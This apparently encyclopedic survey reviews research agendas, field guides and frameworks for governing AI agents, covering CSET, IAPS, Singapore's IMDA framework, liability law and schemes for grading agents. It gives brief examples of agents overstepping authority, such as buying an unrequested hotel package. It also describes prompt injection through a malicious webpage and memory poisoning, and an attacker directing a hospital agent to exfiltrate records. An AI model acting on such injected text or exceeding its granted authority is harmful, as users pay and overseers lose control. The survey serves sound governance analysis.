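# Research agendas and field guides for governing AI agents

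## Agent governance agendas and their terms

AI agent governance is the set of technical, legal and institutional measures that shape how people build and use AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions toward a goal, through software tools or websites, with little step-by-step human instruction. Since 2024, some think tanks, advocacy groups and academics have tried to identify open questions about governing these systems and to classify the measures that governments and companies might take. Their publications include workshop reports, field guides, law review articles and replies to government consultations. Here, "agenda" refers to any of these publications.

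### From finding a flight to buying one

A chatbot can suggest flights, but the traveler still has to book one. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) uses a similar example to show what developers of agents want to build: a system that finds the cheapest flight, buys the ticket, fills in the passport details and emails the boarding pass. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) makes the same distinction, between a system that writes an itinerary and one that books it and checks it against the traveler's other plans.

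Both systems usually use the same kind of large language model, which on its own only produces text. Scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep memory and act, turns it into an agent. As Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, the scaffolding generates prompts for the model and converts its replies into a form that a browser or another program can execute. For the Lisbon trip, the scaffolding would send the model the request and a list of available tools. The model would reply with text requesting a search on an airline's site, and the scaffolding would run the search and put the results into the next prompt. This repeats until the traveler has a ticket or the agent gets stuck.

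*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "execution path" for the sequence of steps an agent takes. The steps aren't fixed in advance, and the paper notes that two runs of the same agent on the same task may follow different paths. Judging a step therefore requires knowing the steps before it. For example, emailing a PDF is harmless on its own, but it is a leak if the agent has just opened the folder with the passport scan and sends the PDF to a stranger. A check of the email alone would miss the leak.

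### Why acting raises new questions

To borrow an example from Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change*, a chatbot that makes a mistake gives the customer a list of the wrong restaurants, whereas an agent has already booked one. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, treats reversibility as one factor in how severe a failure is. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) warns that some actions, such as contracts and sales, are hard to undo because they trigger further obligations.

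Agents are also harder to check than chatbots. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, observe that people must read a chatbot's output to get any value from it, so using one already involves some human oversight. An agent's user lets it take many steps between checks, so anyone who deploys one accepts "exposure to actions and consequences that no human directly chooses."

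Prompt injection is hidden or hostile text in an agent's input that makes it act against its user's wishes, and every page the agent opens while arranging the Lisbon trip is an input. Hayum and colleagues describe a malicious webpage that leads a purchasing agent to accept a grossly inflated price. Memory can make the damage last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names four capacities of an agent (perception, reasoning, action and memory) and attributes the problem to their interaction. An agent that reads a poisoned attachment, acts on it and remembers it has a persistent fault, which a system without memory could not have. If a hostile page leads the agent to store the false claim that one reseller is always cheapest, the traveler may overpay next year as well.

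The traveler is the agent's principal, the person or organization it acts for, but the airline may see only a visitor to its website. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Two of the measures it assesses, agent IDs and activity logs, recur in nearly every later agenda. An agent ID is an identifier that lets others know they are dealing with an AI system, and it may link to facts about that system, such as its developer. An activity log records what an agent received and did, for later review. If the traveler disputes the charge, a log could help settle whether she asked for that ticket, the agent misunderstood her, or a webpage hijacked the agent.

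Interventions are measures that aim to prevent, reduce or manage risks from agents. They can apply at three layers. At the model layer, a developer can train the model to ignore instructions in webpages. At the system layer, meaning the agent built around the model, a designer can make the scaffolding pause for approval before any payment. At the ecosystem layer, meaning the outside services and infrastructure that agents act on, an airline can turn away agents without an ID. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) uses slightly different categories, separating system-level and infrastructure-level interventions from those in the user interface, such as a control that interrupts an agent mid-task.

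An intervention's governance objective is the goal it serves. Approval before payment serves control, and the log serves visibility. Toner and colleagues point out that objectives can conflict. For example, the log that settles the traveler's dispute may also hold her passport number, which sets visibility against privacy.

### What agents can do in late 2026

The early agendas describe much weaker systems. During a May 2024 workshop, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a book at a library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. *AI Agent Governance*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), collects test results up to December 2024, including one set in which agents completed fewer than 20% of the tasks that take a person an hour or more.

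In late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) describes organizations that delegate product and software work to teams of agents, which set their own subgoals. Agents also do routine office work. IMDA reports that Dayos, a Singapore company, replaced its IT help-desk software in 45 days with an agent that now handles every internal request first, and closes or routes it. Reliability remains a concern. In October 2026, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways, Singapore's government released a starter kit for testing them (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

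So the passages on capability in a 2024 or 2025 agenda are out of date. The questions about who is responsible for an agent's actions have held up better, because agents now do more.

### Field guides, research agendas and frameworks

A field guide introduces a field to people who are new to it. IAPS describes its April 2025 report as an accessible guide to an emerging field. The report covers what agents are, what they can do, what might go wrong and what measures people have proposed.

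A research agenda lists questions to study. The clearest example is *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* (Pratt and Khan, 2025), published by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, civil society groups and academics. The paper sets out 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones for policymakers and researchers. It recommends that governments gather evidence, partly through regulatory sandboxes, before writing prescriptive rules. A regulatory sandbox is a trial of a new product supervised by a regulator, whereas a technical sandbox isolates software so that it cannot affect other systems. Both terms appear in this literature, sometimes in the same document.

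A governance framework sets out what organizations should do. Singapore's is the standard example. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced it in Davos on January 22, 2026. According to the ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it is meant for organizations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework is guidance and is not legally binding. IMDA has since revised it with feedback from more than 60 companies, and version 1.5 came out in May 2026.

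IMDA arranges its advice in four parts:

- Assess and bound the risks upfront: decide whether an agent suits the job at all, and limit the tools and data it can reach.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable: settle who is responsible for what, and mark the points at which a person must approve.
- Implement technical controls and processes: test the agent before release and monitor it afterwards.
- Enable end-user responsibility: tell users what the agent can do and train them to supervise it.

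Approval thresholds show how IMDA's guidance differs from a research agenda. Joshi asks developers how they define the thresholds above which an agent needs its user's approval. IMDA tells organizations to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and includes Dayos's scheme as an example. Dayos scored each type of help-desk ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer signs off on the repair. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. IMDA also warns that people who supervise a reliable system start to trust it too much, and recommends that organizations track how often reviewers overrule the agent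 and how long they take to respond.

Advice of this kind has to be given before the research is settled. IMDA concedes that researchers are still studying how far systems of several agents bring new kinds of risk. Some sensible-sounding measures may also do less than expected. In the tests in *When Agent Governance Helps*, adding a comprehensive governance procedure to an agent's instructions improved results only when the model had reasoning capacity to spare. With the strongest models, replacing the general procedure with a definition of finished work for each task raised the score from 40% to 68% on prior-authorization cases, in which a health insurer decides whether to approve a treatment in advance. These results concern written instructions, mostly in health-care administration, and provide little evidence about limits on what an agent can access. IMDA prefers system-enforced limits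 to prompt instructions, which an agent may "forget" or an attacker may bypass.

Raji and Bashir described Singapore's framework as the only formal one for agents, but there are now others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, a top-ten list of risks from OWASP (a nonprofit that works on software security), and IAPS's field guide. The three kinds of document therefore overlap, and a reader can use a good introduction as a manual. Singapore is reviewing its frameworks again to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

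### The agendas in order

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, led the two main forerunners of these agendas, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* in 2023 and *Visibility into AI Agents* in January 2024. The first agendas themselves appeared in autumn 2024.

- October 2024: Toner and colleagues publish the report of their workshop for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.
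- January 2025: Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) approaches the subject from law and makes visibility a priority for developers and regulators.
- April 2025: Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sorts agents along several dimensions of agency and draws out what each means for governance.
- April 2025: IAPS publishes its field guide.
- April 2025: Joshi, a fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, puts six questions to developers.
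- September 2025: Partnership on AI publishes Pratt and Khan's research agenda.
- March 2026: Hayum and colleagues, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, answer a call for evidence on agent security from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- April 2026: the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, publishes a report on agents and trust online, which IST's *Q&A* (2026) introduces.
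- July 2026: Raji and Bashir review 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents and sketch a roadmap for further work.

### Four questions to put to each agenda

There is no consensus on how to define an AI agent, and the choice of definition affects which systems a rule would cover. Toner and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, and for them a simple assistant that books flights but must ask before paying counts as moderately agentic. Hayum and colleagues define agents as systems that act "with minimal human oversight," which, read strictly, could exclude the same assistant because it has to ask. If a regulator copied that wording into a rule, a developer might escape the rule by adding a confirmation button, whether or not anyone reads what they confirm.

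Agendas for governing AI agents classify interventions in different ways. Toner and colleagues sort them by type of instrument, into measurement, technical guardrails and legal guardrails. IAPS sorts them by intended outcome. The choice determines which measures are grouped together. IAPS files activity logs under visibility, while Hayum and colleagues treat them as forensic evidence for security teams investigating a break-in. These two purposes may require different records and access for different people.

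The agendas are written for different readers. Joshi writes to developers, Hayum and colleagues to a US agency, and Pratt and Khan to policymakers and researchers. An agenda can cover a topic only briefly simply because its intended readers have no power over it.

An agenda may rank its questions, and three standards for doing so are common. Importance is how much a question matters, tractability is how far work could advance it, and neglectedness is how little work it now gets. An important question may not be neglected, since many people may already be working on it. IAPS calls agent governance as a whole neglected compared with other areas of AI governance, which helps a funder choose the field but not a project within it. IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* describes a workshop whose participants repeatedly returned to security as the most urgent concern. This is a rough ranking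 that depends on who attended. Surveys of experts collect such judgments more systematically.

### Security-focused and rights-focused agendas

The labels "security-focused" and "rights-focused" help in comparing the priorities of agendas. A security-focused agenda starts from attack, misuse and loss of control, and the CNAS submission is a clear example. A rights-focused agenda starts from harm to users' privacy, autonomy and legal protection. Joshi's questions fit this second label, as does the Future of Privacy Forum's *Minding Mindful Machines* (2025), which opens with the privacy and data protection risks of agents.

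The labels describe where an agenda starts, and the two kinds of agenda overlap considerably. Joshi's first question, for example, is about hacking. Medical information appears in both documents. Hayum and colleagues imagine an attacker who directs a hospital's database agent to extract patients' records, while Joshi imagines a scheduling agent that works as designed and infers a user's medical conditions from email and calendar entries. Better defenses against intruders would help in the first case but not the second.

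Several groups fit neither label. Toner and colleagues put technical safeguards and legal doctrine under separate headings and discuss the trade-offs between objectives at length. Pratt and Khan start from the lack of evidence. IAPS's list of risks leans toward security, opening with malicious use, accidents and loss of control, but its interventions also include liability rules and fair access to agents.

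## CSET's 2024 workshop report

The earliest of these agendas, by Toner and colleagues, has 18 authors, five of whom organized the workshop behind it for CSET. The others include a research scientist at Google DeepMind, an office director at DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the head of policy at METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models) and five legal scholars. Two of the legal scholars disagree about how far the law of principals and agents suits AI.

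### Four scales of agency

Toner and colleagues decline to draw a line between agents and other AI systems. They describe four characteristics, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- Goal complexity: more agentic systems pursue long-term or varied goals, and less agentic ones carry out single, explicitly defined tasks.
- Environment complexity: more agentic systems cope with open-ended settings, where many actions are possible and it is hard to model what will happen next.
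- Independent planning and adaptation: more agentic systems make their own plans and change them as circumstances change, and less agentic ones follow steps that someone else specified.
- Direct action: more agentic systems act on their environment themselves, and less agentic ones give a person information to act on.

Hacking is one of the report's examples. A chatbot that advises a hacker scores low on direct action because it affects the world only through what the hacker chooses to do. A system that wins a capture-the-flag contest (a staged hacking competition) plans and acts alone, but in a simplified setting. A system that carries out a complete intrusion from one general instruction scores high on all four scales.

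The corporate example ranges from a personal assistant, to an agent that manages a factory's production schedule and inventory, to a "CEO-AI" that sets a company's objectives and negotiates with its suppliers. The assistant's score for environment complexity depends on whether it uses a few fixed booking services or the open web through its user's browser, so the same model can be more or less agentic depending on what its developer connects it to.

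The four scales work well as a description, but they don't supply the threshold a statute usually needs. A trading program that acts directly but plans very little has almost the opposite profile to a planning tool that only makes recommendations, and the scheme gives no rule for which of them a law on agents should cover. Later legal writers have met the same difficulty. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), two of whose writers also worked on the CSET report, defines an agent as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert, but adds that law and policy would probably need a less demanding definition. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) quotes CSET's wording as a general account of what agents are, and also leaves the formal definition for later.

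### The library book

The agent that got a library reservation wrong at the workshop had done better in earlier trials. In one, it picked the correct book but sent it to the wrong branch, and in another it made no mistakes.

Toner and colleagues explain that errors compound. If an agent completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Independence is a simplification, since an agent can notice a mistake and correct it, and researchers were already working on that in 2024. Based on the evidence they had, Toner and colleagues judged agents "not particularly useful today" and thought widespread adoption unlikely without further advances.

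Agents advanced quickly. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which orders groceries, reserves restaurant tables and books flights by clicking and typing in a browser, as Kolt describes in *Governing AI Agents*. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 448* (2026), METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that time horizons would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecast much too conservative. Also in March, Hayum and colleagues described long autonomous runs and interactions between agents as increasingly common.

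The workshop's participants correctly expected agents to progress first in software engineering, because a developer can quickly check whether code works and use the result to train the next version of the agent. METR's time horizon is based mostly on software tasks, so it is weaker evidence of how well agents can do errands on badly designed websites.

### Measuring agents and their effects

Many tests of AI examine a model's outputs on their own. An agent can also fail through its contact with payment systems, websites and other software, and if the tests leave those out, the failures first appear in real use. The workshop's participants wanted more realistic test environments. They also wanted data on what agents do to the world after release, much as environmental agencies measure pollution in addition to the checks that manufacturers carry out. Toner and colleagues suggest five kinds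 of such data:

- effects on jobs, such as layoffs in sectors that seem vulnerable to automation
- adoption rates, from surveys of consumers and businesses
- the share of web traffic that comes from agents
- what people use agents for and how much, in aggregated and anonymized figures from developers
- how far AI companies use agents to automate their own research and development

The difficulty is that AI companies hold some of the data. A statistics office can survey businesses and count layoffs without asking AI companies. Measuring agents' web traffic requires websites to tell agents from people, so it depends partly on agent IDs. Only AI companies can supply the last two kinds of data.

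CSET held a second workshop in July 2025, solely on the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that AI research could speed up sharply inside companies with few visible signs outside. It replaces the single item from 2024 with 14 indicators, including how computing power is divided between experiments designed by people and by AI, and the gap between a company's best internal and public models. It marks six indicators as especially valuable and six as especially feasible to collect now. Three are in both groups: the length of task that AI can complete, measures of the pace of research, and researchers' own impressions.

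Outsiders get most of this information only when companies choose to release it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI, do little to change that. Legal duties could also backfire. Some participants with government experience said that companies already share a good deal informally, and that a strict mandate might lead companies to route those conversations through their lawyers. Outsiders still relied mostly on voluntary disclosure in August 2026. The first recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are that companies publish such information and that Congress legislate for transparency. Saif Khan had helped to organize CSET's second workshop.

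Kolt, who co-wrote the 2024 report, also worked on *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which provides a kind of evidence that the five items leave out. The index catalogued agents already in use and found that developers disclose a lot about what their agents can do and much less about safety testing. A second edition followed in February 2026.

### Technical guardrails

The report is probably best known for dividing technical measures among the model, system and ecosystem layers, a division IAPS reused in its field guide. The workshop spent most of its time on the system and ecosystem layers because model-level work had plenty of attention elsewhere and so far seemed able to make bad behavior rarer but not to rule out any particular action. The ecosystem layer interested the participants because companies that neither build nor sell agents largely control it. For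 example, a payment processor can refuse a transaction regardless of what the agent's developer has done.

Toner and colleagues sort the measures by five objectives: supporting innovation, visibility, control, trustworthiness (the expectation that an agent will act as its user intends), and security and privacy, which they combine. They don't assign every guardrail to a layer, but the layer is usually clear from who would have to build the guardrail.

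| Objective | Guardrails | Where they mostly sit |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Agent IDs, real-time monitoring, activity logs | System and ecosystem |
| Control | Interruption, reversal, real-time monitoring, access control | System, with help from the ecosystem |
| Trustworthiness | Human review, explainability, testing an agent together with its tools | System, and the model for explainability |
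| Security and privacy | Secure coding, adversarial testing, access control, data minimization, encryption | System and model |

No guardrail in the table serves innovation, which comes up again only in the legal discussion. Access control appears twice because it limits both what an agent may do and who may give it instructions.

Several of these measures are harder to implement than they sound. Giving each agent its own ID requires deciding what counts as one agent. A thousand personalized copies of the same product, each run by a different user, could count as one agent or a thousand. Agents work so fast that monitoring has to be automatic, but an AI monitor is a second opaque system. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause damage, so an off switch may also need to restore an earlier state. Toner returned to the subject of control in a 2026 discussion of containment failures.

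Human review, the usual response to a doubtful action, works only if the reviewer has the power to intervene and gets timely, understandable information they can act on. Toner and colleagues also suggest that agents learn to recognize which of their actions are irreversible and ask for approval before taking them. The traveler from section one would then be asked before the payment, but not before every search.

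### Visibility against privacy

Anything that lets outsiders see what an agent does may also let them see what its user does. A personal agent could hold material at least as private as a search history, and users who trust it may be slow to delete old conversations. Police with a warrant and hackers who break into the provider's servers can read any of this data that the provider can read. The provider may also have reserved the right to sell it.

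The severity of the conflict depends on the design. Toner and colleagues give the example of platforms that look for known child abuse images among the photos their users share. The platform computes a hash, a short code derived from the file, and compares it with the hashes of known images, so nobody has to look at the photos. However, the platform still needs the photos in unencrypted form. The design of activity logs matters too. If the log stays on the traveler's own device, she can use it to dispute a charge, but a regulator who suspects that an agent has overcharged thousands of people won't see the pattern. If the provider keeps the logs, the regulator can check them for that pattern, but a thief can also target them.

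Other objectives conflict as well. Keeping less data leaves an agent less able to adapt to its user, and security training can make it perform worse. Human review builds trust but reduces the benefit of having an agent work alone.

Toner and colleagues describe these conflicts but do not rank the objectives. They say that a complete, prioritized framework was beyond the scope of the workshop, and invite others to work on selecting and ordering the goals. That limit was defensible, because a ranking agreed by those 18 people would have had no special authority and would probably have been vague, since both a Google DeepMind scientist and a DARPA official would have had to accept it.

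The report explains what is at stake when visibility and privacy conflict, but it gives regulators no method for choosing between them, which is the hardest part. Regulators make that choice whenever they require developers to keep logs for a year or forbid them to. The report could have gone further without a general ranking by considering each use separately. Visibility has a strong claim to come first in banking, where firms already keep records for auditors, as does privacy for an agent that someone confides in about their health.

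The 2026 report marks its most valuable indicators, so CSET's workshops can set priorities. But picking indicators was easier than choosing between visibility and privacy. It's mostly a factual question which indicators are more informative, while choosing between visibility and privacy means favoring some people's interests over others'.

### The open legal questions

Existing law already covers much of what agents do. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has stated that there is no exemption for AI, and an agent in a hospital or a bank falls under the rules for that sector. It is less clear which standard courts will use when an agent causes harm. Toner and colleagues set out three from US tort law, the law on compensating people for injuries:

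- Negligence: the victim must show that someone with a duty of care failed to take reasonable care. Doctors and lawyers answer to the standards of their own profession.
- Strict liability: the defendant pays however careful they were. Courts apply it mainly to abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives.
- Product liability: the seller pays for harm from a defective product. Courts have generally not held software companies liable to users in this way.

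A victim can bring all three claims over the same event, and early rulings will shape later ones.

Negligence often depends on whether someone should have foreseen the harm, and most crimes require a guilty state of mind. Courts could decide that an AI agent has no mental states. On some readings of the law, its user and developer would then escape vicarious liability (liability for someone else's wrong), because the agent could not have committed a wrong. Toner and colleagues warn that this might shift more liability away from companies and users than anyone wants. Judges could prevent this by attributing a state of mind to the agent, as they already do with corporations.

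Juries often judge a defendant's care by comparing it with normal industry practice, so the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 could gain some legal force. The problem is that the companies would then help set the standard by which juries judge them.

Tort law also has limits under any standard. Lawsuits are expensive, mostly come after the harm, and work better for physical injury than for purely financial loss. Many small losses are hard to pursue except through a class action. Tort law is especially poorly suited to a traveler whose agent overpaid for one ticket, because the loss is both small and purely financial.

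The report is more optimistic about innovation. Credit card companies developed better security after they became liable for fraud, and insurance might lead to similar improvements in AI, since insurers have to assess risk accurately and their customers want lower premiums. This looked less certain by 2025. Skeptics at the workshop behind Lawfare's *Proceedings*, which O'Keefe and Lior co-wrote as they did the CSET report, pointed out that insurance seems to have done little to improve companies' cybersecurity. Insurers are starting to sell policies for AI, but it is not yet clear whether they can gather the data needed to price the risk.

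### The disagreement over agency law

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as employees and brokers, and it sometimes makes the principal liable for what the agent does. Applying it to AI requires identifying a principal. The user is the obvious candidate, but less so when a chatbot has contributed to the user's suicide or an agent has done something very different from what the user intended. One suggestion at the workshop was to recognize several principals, including the user, the app developer and the model developer. But they may want different things, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* gives the example of two customers' agents haggling with each other when the same company runs both.

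Toner and colleagues report that one of them, identified in the endnotes as Anat Lior, thinks agency law is a good tool for managing harm from AI, and that another, Noam Kolt, has reservations. Lior's model is *respondeat superior*, the rule that an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Raji and Bashir add that Lior wants lawmakers to amend agency law to recognize computer programs as agents.

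Kolt uses agency law only as an "analytic lens" for problems such as disloyalty or an agent that knows more than its principal. He doubts that the usual remedies would transfer. A bonus might not change how an AI agent pursues a goal, a supervisor can't keep up with one that works very fast, and it is unclear what effect a fine would have. He also notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law, treats computer programs "at present" as instruments of the people who use them.

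Under agency law, a principal is ordinarily not bound by acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that agency law therefore stops being useful just where AI is most troublesome. Suppose the traveler asks for a flight and her AI agent also buys a hotel package. If the law treats the agent as her instrument, the purchase looks like her own mistake. If the law treats it as her legal agent, she can argue that it had no authority to buy the package, and the hotel may have nobody to pursue. Lior's employment analogy avoids part of this problem, because an employer can be liable for an employee's careless act without having authorized it. The analogy fits a company that deploys agents in its business better than a person booking a vacation.

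Companies also have an interest in whether the law treats software as responsible for its own actions. Air Canada once argued that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses the case and criticizes legal scholars for applying a "duck test" that treats software as a legal agent if it behaves like one.

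### Duties without personhood

The report's last legal question is whether an AI agent could itself be a party to a lawsuit. Several participants stressed that legal personhood is a tool that lawmakers can shape for a purpose. Corporations, for example, have legal personhood even though they are not human.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, with two co-authors, have since proposed an answer that doesn't require personhood. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers, at least in high-stakes settings, to design them to refuse illegal orders. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this legal actorship without legal personhood. The proposal also changes the question about states of mind, because it aims to prevent the unlawful act and relies less on proving afterwards what anyone foresaw.

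They present the proposal as a complement to suing principals, and the case for it is strongest in government. Officials and the state often have immunity from lawsuits, and AI agents do not fear prison or disgrace. Participants at the 2025 workshop disagreed about whether liability would restrain private companies, but according to Lawfare, few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than its human agents.

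Legal personhood for AI agents remains unsettled, especially for agents without an owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes a registry that would reject any agent without a clear owner. An agent that later lost its owner could keep working only until its credentials expired, after which every service in the scheme would refuse it. The paper leaves open whether the law should instead recognize such an agent as a person, and on what conditions.

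## Academic agendas

### Agents as one cell in a grid

Academics were cataloguing the technical problems of AI governance before anyone wrote an agenda for agents alone. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) collected problems that scientists and engineers would have to solve before regulators could carry out their plans. For example, policymakers in several countries favor watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, but it is unclear whether current methods would do what those policymakers want or keep working as models improve.

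Reuel and colleagues arrange the problems in a grid. The rows are six capacities that people who govern AI need: assessing AI systems, getting access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, turning principles into concrete requirements, and monitoring the AI industry as a whole. The columns are four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. The cell for verification and computing power, for example, contains the problem of confirming where a chip is and what its owner has run on it.

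Only one cell, assessment of models and algorithms, has an entry specifically on agents. That entry covers methods for evaluating single agents and groups of them. Other entries, such as the one on outside access to logs of how people use a system, also matter for agents, but readers have to identify these themselves. The columns follow a model's development from data and chips to release, so the websites, payment processors and other agents that an agent interacts with all fall under deployment.

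The grid is more useful for matching people to work. Reuel and colleagues include a guide that directs cryptographers, hardware engineers, statisticians and others to problems that suit their training. They take no position on whether any measure is desirable and warn that some could be abused. For example, chips that reveal secret training runs could also reveal what legitimate users are doing on the same hardware.

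Alan Chan and Lewis Hammond helped write the paper, and each later led a 2025 agenda that divides up the subject of agents itself. Kolt instead organizes his legal analysis around the relationship between principals and agents, and Raji and Bashir's 2026 review is based on the published literature.

### Grading a single agent

Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, start from the agent itself. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, they compare seven definitions from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and settle on four properties:

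- Autonomy is how far the agent can act without outside direction.
- Efficacy is how much the agent can change its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people.
- Goal complexity is how far the agent can break a goal into parts, put them in order and trade them off.
- Generality is the range of different tasks the agent can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each property from 0 to 5, whereas CSET's four scales have no marked levels. The autonomy grades, which come from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars, run from A.0, for a system that does only what its principal dictates, to A.5, for one that does everything without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't think developers should aim for A.5 unless the system has limited capabilities, contained effects and robust alignment with human wishes.

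Rating an agent's efficacy requires judging both its impact and its environment. In a simulated environment, such as a game, people can usually undo what the agent does. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it moves things itself.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the agent's impact as constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and combine that with the environment:

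| Efficacy grade | What earns it |
|---|---|
| E.0 | The agent can only watch, whatever the environment |
| E.1 | Constrained impact in a simulation |
| E.2 | Constrained impact through people, or intermediate impact in a simulation |
| E.3 | Constrained physical impact, intermediate impact through people, or comprehensive impact in a simulation |
| E.4 | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive impact through people |
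| E.5 | Comprehensive physical impact |

The four grades together make up an agent's profile. For example, a Waymo self-driving car drives by itself and may ask a person for help in unusual cases, so its autonomy is A.4. It has a substantial effect on a physical environment, and nobody can undo a collision, so its efficacy is E.4. Its main goal is a safe trip, but it must balance safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route and obeys traffic law, so its goal complexity is GC.4. It can do only driving tasks, so its generality is G.2.

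Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, has a different profile when it can use tools such as a browser. Its autonomy is A.3 because it carries out long sequences of steps alone but needs its user for critical decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place it mainly in the mediated environment and rate its efficacy E.3. Its goal complexity is again GC.4 because it can pursue several objectives at once, and its generality is G.3 because it works across unrelated subjects.

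| Property | Waymo car | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Governance question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.4 | A.3 | How closely must someone watch it, and who can override it? |
| Efficacy | E.4 | E.3 | What safety checks should come before release? |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.4 | How can anyone tell whether it is pursuing the intended goal? |
| Generality | G.2 | G.3 | Can the regulator of one sector cover it? |

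A transport regulator can put all four questions to Waymo, because the car does only one kind of work. The answers would include continuous monitoring, a means of override and an impact assessment before the cars reach the road. Claude is harder to govern because it is general. The same model might book a trip in the morning and summarize a patient's records in the afternoon, so no sector's regulator sees everything it does. The two systems get the same grade for goal complexity, but the car is probably easier to check, since anyone can see whether it arrived safely. A user who asks an agent for a long research report may be unable to judge the result. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest two approaches for such cases: scalable oversight (methods for supervising work too complex to check directly) and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings.

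The profiles also show why autonomy alone is a poor basis for a rule. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy level, A.3, as Claude with tools, although it can affect nothing beyond the game.

As with CSET's scales, the result depends on what a developer connects to the model. Tools raise efficacy, and memory raises goal complexity because the agent can follow a plan for longer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore favor reassessing an agent regularly and for each deployment. They leave open the question of when a modified agent becomes a different agent.

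Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that Claude can act directly through software, but none of the three environments in their efficacy table covers this case, which matters most for today's agents. For example, an agent that pays for a ticket through a browser isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a person to make the payment, and doesn't move any physical object.

Graders can also disagree. AlphaGo gets E.1 because the rules of Go limit what it can change, but a grader who counted its complete mastery of the game as comprehensive control of a simulated environment would give it E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the grades need better measures. One candidate is "empowerment", a score from 0 to 1 for how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. A score below about a third would count as constrained impact, and one above about two thirds as comprehensive.

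Even with perfect measurement, a profile would describe one agent at a time. The airline couldn't learn from it who sent the agent that is trying to buy a ticket, or how that agent will behave when it interacts with another agent.

### Infrastructure outside the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda for agent infrastructure, the technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape its dealings with others. The paper compares agents to drivers and this infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and emergency lanes, which make a road safer whoever is driving, while training improves the driver. It divides agent infrastructure into three functions and lists nine research directions, each with its limitations and open questions.

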